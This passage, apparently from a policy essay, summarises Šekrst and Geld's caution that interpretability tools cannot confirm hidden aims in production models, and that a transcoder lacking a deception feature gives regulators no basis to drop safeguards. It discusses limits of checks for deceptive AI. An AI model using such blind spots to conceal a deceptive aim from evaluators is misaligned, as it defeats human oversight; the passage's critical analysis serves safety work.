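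Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who believes a tool reveals a model's true thoughts will treat its output as testimony and a lack of alarming output as clearing the model. They also note that the tools are hardest to verify where regulators would most like to use them. Researchers can check a claim about ordinary behavior by intervening in the model, but they know the right answer about a hidden aim only when someone has planted that aim, so they have no such answer for a production model.

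Regulators should not treat the absence of a deception feature in a replacement model as a reason to remove a safeguard against deception. An evaluator cannot suppress a feature that the transcoder lacks, and so cannot begin the confirmatory test on which the whole scheme depends.
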